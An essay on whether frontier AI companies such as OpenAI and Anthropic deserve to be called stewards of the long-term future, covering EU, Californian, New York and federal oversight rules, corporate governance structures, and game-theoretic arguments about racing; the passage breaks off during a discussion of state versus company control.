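# Private AI Companies as Stewards of the Long-Term Future, and the Effect on Democratic Oversight

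## Who builds frontier AI and what democratic oversight means

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at any given time. Unlike programs that do one job, such as reading X-rays or recommending films, the same frontier system can write software, draft a contract and plan an experiment. A frontier firm is a private company that develops such systems. There are only a handful, and their leaders publish essays about the future their products will bring, often presenting the company as its careful guardian. People disagree about whether the companies deserve that role, and about whether describing them this way makes it harder for the public to keep them in check.

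Because the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a proxy that a court can measure. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A developer takes on heavier duties once it and its affiliates bring in more than $500 million a year. Operations are easy to count, but they don't measure capability, so an equally capable model trained with fewer operations than the threshold would fall outside the statute. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

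Transformative AI is a different idea, defined by its effects. It means AI that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Company leaders more often speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI as an imagined system able to perform every human intellectual task, and complains that nobody has defined it clearly. These visions are mostly about transformative AI or AGI, while governments' legal powers apply to particular models that a company has built or is building.

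Three companies lead frontier AI development in December 2026: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). They hold unreleased models that are stronger than any on sale. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research, including research on its own successors. Some of what the companies learn has immediate public consequences. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

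The companies building frontier AI are also very large businesses, though some have unusual ownership structures. Basu reported at the end of September that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The prospectus also included a warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

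### The four powers of oversight

Democratic oversight is the public's power, through institutions that answer to it, to authorise, inspect, correct and stop an activity. Democracies have long exercised all four powers over medicines and nuclear plants, and those industries show roughly what each power requires in practice.

To authorise something is to decide beforehand whether it may happen. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial results and approved the drug. The company has to show that the drug is safe and works. If the evidence is weak, the drug stays off the market without the FDA having to prove that it would hurt anyone.

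Inspection lets regulators see for themselves what a company is doing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They have offices on site, walk through the control room and read the logs. The plant's owner chooses what goes into its own reports, but not what the inspectors look at.

Regulators can require corrections while an activity continues. When a side effect turns up after a drug has reached pharmacies, the FDA can require a new warning on the label. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the U.S. nuclear regulator ordered operators to prepare to keep their reactors cool through a long loss of power, and none had to close a plant to comply.

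The last resort is to stop the activity altogether. In March 1987 the same regulator ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

The powers depend on one another. A regulator that cannot inspect will rarely know what to correct, and will probably use its power to stop only after an accident. Democratic oversight also requires that the public can tell whether officials are using these powers on its behalf. Officials who used all four powers in secret, on criteria that no legislature had debated and no court could review, might control a company effectively, but they would not meet this condition.

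Neither industry is a perfect model for AI. A writer for the legal and policy site Just Security points out that scientists can test a drug as a discrete compound with a known formula, whereas a frontier model consists of billions of numerical parameters. The European Commission, in its overview of the *AI Act*, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. An examiner can run many tests on a model and still not know how it will behave in situations they didn't cover.

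A bigger difficulty is that a frontier model can do harm before it goes on sale. The comparison with medicines tends to hide this, because a new drug can hurt few people besides trial volunteers before it is sold, so requiring approval at that point catches most of the danger. A frontier firm first uses a new model inside the company, perhaps for months, and some of the risks that worry legislators arise then. Under California's law, large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's own controls. In this respect a frontier model is more like a nuclear reactor, which can do harm from the day the operator switches it on, even if nobody has bought the electricity. Regulators also cannot always stop a model after its release. They can order a company to withdraw one that runs on the company's computers, but they cannot recall the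 copies once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has binding rules for the most advanced models and has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, but only California's is in force so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study, describes all three. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, although several bills are before Congress and the White House has a voluntary agreement with the main companies.

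The EU has three of the four powers: it can inspect, correct and stop, but it does not authorise. A company must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the serious risks, but it need not wait for permission. The Commission can request documents and information, and can ask for access to the model itself to evaluate it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that this applies to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to provide information. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may ask a company to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw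 or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

It is unclear how hard the EU will press companies. The European Commission describes technical talks with them as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. (GPAI is the Act's shorthand for general-purpose AI.) These requests are an early and fairly mild use of the power to inspect, much less severe than ordering a recall.

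California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure (Center Forward, 2026). A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk, and must follow it or face civil penalties. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Brookings aptly describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. The state can hold a company to its own framework, but it has no power to write a better one or to approve or recall a model.

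In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do (ARI, 2026). This is slightly overstated, because California requires large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Some officials may therefore know a little about unreleased models, although the companies write the summaries themselves. The complaint is nearly accurate for the public, because the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the public will get only an annual report of anonymised incidents.

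New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's page on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must register by that date and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also gives 2027 as the start of the Illinois law. To register in New York, a company files details of its ownership and the people whom officials can contact, which is closer to giving notice than to getting approval. Under the New York State Senate's text, large developers must share the cost of administering the law.

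The federal position is the least clear. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls the first federal review framework for frontier models. The order invites companies to submit an unreleased model for government assessment up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The president had little choice about licensing. According to another Just Security analysis, a mandatory permit would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

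Some observers think a permit system has arrived anyway. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it from the public, CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), considers it voluntary in name only. The White House disagrees, and said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that statement but concluded that AI companies "need to keep the government happy".

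It is hard to know who is right without the text of the framework. If the critics are right, federal officials have something like a power to authorise, but under rules that citizens cannot read. If the White House is right, no such power exists. In either case, Americans cannot see such a power being used or hold anyone responsible for misusing it.

### Two separate questions

A steward looks after something on behalf of others and answers to them for it. Calling frontier firms stewards of the long-term future raises the normative question of whether private companies should steer that future for everyone else. It also raises the causal question of whether this description weakens the public's power to authorise, inspect, correct and stop what they do.

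Critics often ask together how private AI companies affect democratic oversight and whether they have a right to direct the technology's future. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the excitement around AGI serves a political programme that "displaces democratic oversight" and presents private actors as "the rightful stewards of humanity's technological destiny". The companies' admirers assert that right, and Belsunces Gonçalves disputes it. The argument rests on theory and on a reading of statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters. This is good evidence of how these people present themselves, but much weaker evidence that any legislature gave up a power as a result.

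Whether a private company should be a steward is a separate question from whether calling it one weakens oversight. Suppose a private company runs a town's reservoir honestly and competently, under a contract that makes it answerable to the residents. The town council calls it the steward of the water and, reasoning that a steward owes somebody an account, hires an inspector. This company should be the steward, and the word has, if anything, helped oversight. Now suppose instead that the company hides bad test results, but years of warm talk about stewardship have persuaded the council to give up its own testing. This company should not be the steward, and the word has weakened oversight.

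Both answers can also be yes. The company deserves its position, but the council has stopped testing because everyone trusts the company, and the water stays clean until the company changes hands. A good record at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore not show that the language of stewardship is harmless. Even if that language were proven harmful, the question of who should be in charge instead would remain open.

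The two questions also need different evidence. Answering the normative question requires a standard for when anyone has the right to make decisions for other people, and a judgment about whether these companies meet it. Answering the causal question requires comparing the oversight that exists with the oversight that would have existed if the companies had described themselves more modestly. The EU's enforcement powers and the state laws all arrived while company leaders were publishing their grandest visions, which counts against a simple claim that talk of stewardship displaced oversight. But the dates alone cannot settle the question, because the same laws might have come sooner, or with a power to authorise, if legislators had heard less about stewardship.

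## What a steward is, and whether AI companies qualify

A medieval steward ran an estate on behalf of its lord. The steward could hire labourers and sell grain without asking each time, but the lord could inspect the accounts and replace the steward if they looked wrong. Modern stewards can likewise use their own judgment but must answer for the result.

A steward differs from an owner, an agent and a guardian. The owner of a wood can fell it to pay a gambling debt without having to explain the decision to anyone. An agent acts for someone else but must follow instructions, so a broker whose client has ordered a sale cannot keep the shares because they seem likely to rise. A guardian decides for people thought unable to decide for themselves, such as small children, and can overrule them for their own good. A steward's beneficiaries are competent adults who can overrule the steward.

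A trustee is a steward whose duties a court will enforce. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, describes the usual legal arrangement. A "settlor" hands property to a trustee, who manages it for identifiable beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee breaks the terms. Stewardship can also exist without a deed or a court. For example, the elders who look after a fishing village's reef may be stewards purely by custom, provided that the villagers can question and replace them.

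Management researchers use "steward" to describe how a manager is motivated. In *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson challenged the assumption that managers serve themselves unless owners watch them closely. They argued that some managers identify so strongly with an organisation that its success satisfies them more than personal gain would. In their view, monitoring these managers wastes money and may demotivate them, so owners do better to give them more discretion.

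This is roughly what AI companies ask for when they ask for trust. But Davis and his co-authors treated the relationship as a choice that each side makes without being sure of the other. The organisation does best if both choose trust, but an owner who trusts a self-serving manager gets exploited, so a cautious owner may prefer controls. The public cannot see a chief executive's motives any better than shareholders can. The managers in the theory also answer to principals who hired them and can dismiss them. Good motives may make someone a better steward, but they don't make that person accountable to anyone.

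The definition yields four questions that an outsider can check without reading anybody's mind:

1. Who entrusted the steward with the task?
2. For whose benefit must the steward act?
3. Who can inspect what the steward does?
4. Who can remove the steward?

The first two separate a steward from an owner. The other two give content to the duty to answer, because people can't hold a steward to account unless they can find out what it has done and act on what they find. The power to inspect or remove the steward must belong to the beneficiaries or to someone who answers to them, because a steward whose friends hold that power answers to its friends instead.

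A trustee of an American company pension qualifies as a steward fairly easily. The employer sets up the plan and names the trustee in a written document. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires the trustee to act solely in the interest of the plan's members. Members can demand the plan's documents, large plans must file audited annual reports, and the Labor Department can examine the books. The employer can usually replace the trustee, and a court can do so if a member or the department sues over a breach of duty.

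The members in this example did not choose the trustee, but their ability to inspect and sue afterwards protects them. It would therefore be unfair to fail an AI company simply because humanity never voted to appoint it, when no such vote is possible. A company with a weak answer to the first question might make up for it with strong answers to the last two.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. Its legal purpose was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and donors gave it $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. An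 ordinary company could hardly promise that, since its shareholders would bear the cost.

Donations did not cover OpenAI's computing costs, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the charity's control and capped investors' returns at up to a hundred times their investment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that the directors had to further the charity's mission, that most of them were independent and held no equity, and that the charity would govern any AGI.

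On paper, OpenAI had good answers to the first two questions. Founders and donors had entrusted the charity with a purpose, and the beneficiary was humanity. But humanity cannot sue, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can enforce its directors' duties. Day-to-day oversight therefore depended on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive.

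The board used that power on 17 November 2023. It dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it and gave the public few details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the company's computing power, assured them of jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

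OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove the chief executive but could not make the removal last. When a court removes a pension trustee, the fund stays in place and a successor takes it over. OpenAI's main assets were skilled employees, who could quit, and another company's servers, which that company could withdraw. Employees and a supplier, both with large financial stakes, reversed the board's decision, though neither had been appointed to represent humanity's interests.

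In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity would have kept shares but given up control. *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, to block the plan. Its main argument was that the two officials could enforce the charity directors' duty to the public in court, whereas only shareholders, who have a financial interest in profit, could sue the new company's directors over how they balanced profit and public benefit.

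In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a different restructuring. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, and the company must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance. In exchange, OpenAI got to remove the cap on profits, and the Foundation received about 26% of the shares.

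The weak point is the Foundation's limited independence from the company it is meant to oversee. At the outset, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required at least two separate directors within a year, which is still few.

OpenAI can best answer the last two questions by pointing to the attorneys general, who are elected and work outside the company. They can demand information and sue. But they answer to the voters of two American states, while OpenAI's charter refers to humanity. People in Brazil or India have no comparable official to turn to.

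### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and "the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty is weaker than a pension trustee's, because a trustee who balanced the members' interests against those of outside investors would be breaking the law.

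Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give its public purpose some weight. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that directors lean towards stockholders because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, while the general public bears many of AI's risks without having signed any contract. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trustees' power was to grow from electing one of five directors to electing three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the board now has seven seats and the Trust elects four of them.

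Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees have picked their own successors since. They serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one empty seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

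When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect, because trustees work mainly through the directors they choose. The filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model as one of these steps.

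For a time, the Trust's appointees did not even hold a majority on the board. loops counted six directors in early October 2026, three from the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The trustees had not yet replaced a director who left one of the Trust's seats in May. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. The Trust's main power is to fill four board seats, and it should not have left one empty for months while the company was preparing to go public.

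Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 did not change the Trust's four board seats, but it gave the founders more power. A company owned by the seven co-founders received a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic warned in the filing that buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it for 90 days.

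Anthropic justified this arrangement by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a passage quoted in a Reuters story, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The first question of the test is awkward because the founders wrote the mission, and the company they run proposed them as its stewards. The arrangement may well protect the mission from impatient investors, but it also protects the founders from removal, which the description of them as stewards leaves out.

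It is less clear who could override the Trust. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no override in the company's pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors are less of a concern than before, but the people the Trust exists to check can overrule it.

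Outsiders have had trouble inspecting any of this. On 22 October, four days before the filing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the terms governing the Trust remained undisclosed, in a story Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The listing has helped somewhat, because a public company must publish audited accounts and tell investors about serious risks. But those rules exist to protect investors, and a risk that falls entirely on other people may not matter to them.

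The public cannot enforce the Trust's duties either. The Trust is a "purpose trust", a legal form with a declared aim and no named beneficiaries, so somebody else must have the right to sue. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who approve something unsafe and profitable. Anthropic's directors have something like a steward's relationship with the Trust, which can replace four of them, but the Trust has no such relationship with humanity, because trustees choose and reappoint one another and nobody who represents the public can dismiss them.

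### Whether the structures can hold

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, intending to make it dirtier and more profitable. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but one vote in millions changes nothing, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and adopt the dirty strategy first. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise profit. Hart and Zingales suggested moving power away from shareholders, through unequal voting rights or boards that resemble a charity's.

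OpenAI and Anthropic did this, but the Harvard Law Review chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong source of pressure. A young AI company cannot pay its researchers and computing suppliers enough in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Because their shares could multiply in value, they have more reason to favour a gamble than someone on a salary, who wants the company to be stable. They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

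The November crisis is the chapter's main evidence, and it shows the leverage more clearly than the motive. The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened, and employees may have thought the board had simply blundered. In March 2024, a law firm that had reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the employees did not overturn a decision to put safety before money, though the board that published this conclusion had an interest in it.

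The end of the profit cap is better evidence of drift. OpenAI had presented the cap as a way to give most of AGI's value to everyone, but *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that investors made their funding conditional on its removal. OpenAI then removed the cap. Because the company needed capital, investors could set terms without a shareholder revolt or hostile bid.

The founders' share at Anthropic prevents the takeover that Hart and Zingales feared, but the company still depends on its suppliers. Amazon and Google, which both sell it computing capacity, held 14.6% and 13.4% of its stock around the time of the listing, in shares with no vote on general matters. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion. A supplier on that scale hardly needs a vote to influence the company, although Zinner rightly notes that nothing so far shows a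 supplier using its contracts to press Anthropic.

One remedy the chapter discusses is for a company to give staff more shares if it meets safety goals, but safety is hard to measure, and the harm might appear long after a three-year award has paid out. Another is to borrow from investors who would accept lower returns while the company kept to its mission, but the chapter argues that there are probably too few of them. It concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

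Defenders of these structures can accept much of this and still argue that the structures bind companies more than an ordinary charter does. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, and that a public benefit charter is meant to free directors from that duty. Such a charter does make refusal safer, but Gadinis somewhat overstates the duty, since Delaware's courts have let the boards of ordinary companies refuse generous bids, as Airgas did in 2011.

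The public benefit corporation form makes refusal safer but doesn't require it. Delaware's judges defer to directors on how to balance competing interests, and the Harvard chapter notes that scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies similar latitude. The public has no right to sue, but under Delaware law, holders of $2 million in shares of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At Anthropic's first closing prices, that was about 22,500 shares, which a campaign group could conceivably buy. The group would then have to persuade a judge that the directors had exceeded their very wide discretion.

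The defenders' best example is OpenAI. Because it began as a charity, two elected attorneys general had standing to object when it tried to leave the charity's control, and they obtained conditions they could not have demanded of an ordinary software company. The structure slowed the drift by giving public officials legal grounds to intervene. Anthropic was never a charity and has no equivalent.

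## The case for leaving the lead to careful private firms

A company can fail the test for a steward and still be the best available builder of frontier AI. Defenders of the leading firms can admit that nobody appointed Anthropic or OpenAI to look after humanity, and still argue that careful companies should stay in front because every other arrangement would turn out worse. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

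1. Transformative AI is coming soon, and someone will build it.
2. A careful builder at the front makes the outcome better than leaving the front to careless firms or autocracies.
3. The knowledge needed to steer the technology sits inside the firms.
4. The alternatives, above all control by a single state, are more dangerous.

Dario Amodei comes closest to making the whole argument, though he spreads it across four essays from 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, but that "building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic therefore looked for a "middle way" of building carefully and succeeding commercially, so that other companies had to compete on safety too.

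### Will someone build it anyway?

Critics of the firms seldom dispute that powerful AI is coming soon. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that in the four years to 2026, AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the software at the leading AI firms. The writer Garrison Lovely's objection even depends on rapid progress. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that "No one voted for this" and that if the technology is as transformative as Amodei believes, a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build it at all.

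The claim that someone will build transformative AI is more doubtful. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because technologies follow the money and regulation changes where the money is. In the same essay, Amodei calls the idea that AI will inevitably end in disaster "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that someone will build transformative AI could also be self-fulfilling, if each firm builds it mainly because it expects the others to.

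Amodei's defenders can reply that even a firm that sees through this cannot make the others stop by stopping itself. Whether all the firms could stop or slow down depends on what each gains by racing. A small game helps clarify the disagreement. Its numbers are illustrative, and each player prefers higher ones.

| Game and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: hold back | 4 | 0 |
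| Stag hunt: race | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 3 |

In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. If a firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 75%. Two sensible firms can therefore both slow down without anyone forcing them if they trust each other, but will race if they don't.

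The prisoner's dilemma differs in only one number. Racing against a rival that holds back now yields 5, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, since it yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back and 3 rather than 0 if the rival races. Even complete trust doesn't help, because a firm certain that its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

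Company leaders and officials who oppose binding limits usually talk as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma with China. Their main argument, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), is "If we slow down, China wins." Landemore, a political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the races between firms and between countries are both stag hunts. In their view, everyone gains more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead that might ruin the leader as well, so the players mostly need a way to check on one another.

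Amodei seems to have moved between the two views. Quartz took Amodei's January essay to mean that the prize is so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down, as in a prisoner's dilemma. By September Amodei was proposing that firms in democratic countries slow down together while outside evaluators checked on them, a plan better suited to a stag hunt. Amodei is warier of China, and wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments only as far as compliance can be verified.

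The other leaders' reactions don't show whether the firms are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In the stag hunt above, a firm that means to race gains nothing by persuading its rivals to hold back, so its promise to hold back is fairly believable, but in the prisoner's dilemma it gains 2 points, which makes the promise much less believable. Even in the stag hunt, a firm that is 90% sure of each of five rivals, independently, can be only 59% sure that all five will hold back, which is too low to justify holding back itself.

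Governments can change these payoffs, though, by penalizing racing. A penalty of 2 points would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which 50% trust that the rival will hold back is enough to justify doing the same. A penalty of more than 3 would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Karpf similarly argues that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. Governments can't fine firms in another country's jurisdiction as easily, which is why China matters so much to the argument. Premise 1 gives a firm a decent reason not to stop alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that would slow all its competitors equally.

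### Does a careful leader help?

To support premise 2, Amodei (2026) first argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful leading firm can also improve the others, in a process Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". It publishes safety techniques that competitors can adopt, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

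Responsible practice also attracts good staff. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X".

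The most serious objection, which Amodei concedes, is that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the September essay, he estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If competition from Anthropic brought those levels forward by a year, the company removed about as much time as Amodei, its chief executive, now hopes to gain.

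Amodei's partial answer is that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. On this view, Anthropic's early competition did limited harm and sooner gave researchers something worth studying. The answer is weaker for the past year, when the models were worth studying and Anthropic, as Karpf notes, was winning the race.

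Karpf also doubts that Anthropic will stay careful when caution hurts its business. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but takes "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since the company advertised a $30 trillion potential market and did not delay going public. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Both could be right, because a company can make real sacrifices without ever making one that would lose it the lead. Only a sacrifice that large would show that caution comes first.

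In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Premise 2 does not depend on that claim, because a careful builder could be better than a careless one even if neither was safe enough. But if no company yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people, a careful firm that hurries to build one might cause the same disaster as a careless firm. The premise is strongest for dangers that developers already know how to reduce, such as criminals using a model to attack computer networks.

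### Is the knowledge inside the firms?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In his account, people inside AI companies could see where AI was heading long before policymakers could. The companies have the unreleased models, the training records and the staff who know about recent failures.

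The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best version of this premise in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He argues that if AI improves very quickly, nobody will be able to manage it by drafting regulations, just as nobody can run a military campaign that way, and that someone competent must use judgment as events unfold.

But field commanders answer to a civilian government that can dismiss them. The comparison supports giving the people closest to the technology some discretion, but not letting them set the overall goals. Bostrom himself concludes that fast progress may require an unusually close connection between company and state, with regular meetings between the firm and a government task force, officials working inside the firm, or a permanent oversight board.

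The firms also hold this knowledge partly because the law lets them keep it private. A government could require them to share it or could hire people who have it, though high salaries make hiring hard. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Premise 3 describes the present fairly well but is a poor reason to keep things that way, and knowing how to build AI does not by itself give firms the right to decide what happens to it.

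### Is a single state more dangerous?

In a September 2026 CBS interview, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei about giving up the technology to the government. According to the transcript Lovely quotes, Amodei was willing to consider "the right combination of governments", but worried that a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could".

The worry is reasonable, because a government has police, prisons and an army, and advanced AI might let it use them without relying on many people who could refuse. The Decoder reports that Amodei considers AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda against a country's own population entirely illegitimate, and wants new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent them. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, gives the worry some historical support. Bostrom notes that only a handful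 of congressional leaders knew the project existed. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Franklin Roosevelt died.

But if a company and a government could each abuse the technology "just as easily" as the other, the danger is no reason to prefer the company. Elections, courts and a free press restrain a democratic government, and voters can remove it, whereas nobody who represents the public can remove the people who run Anthropic. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was "merely open to the idea" of governments having a say in their use.

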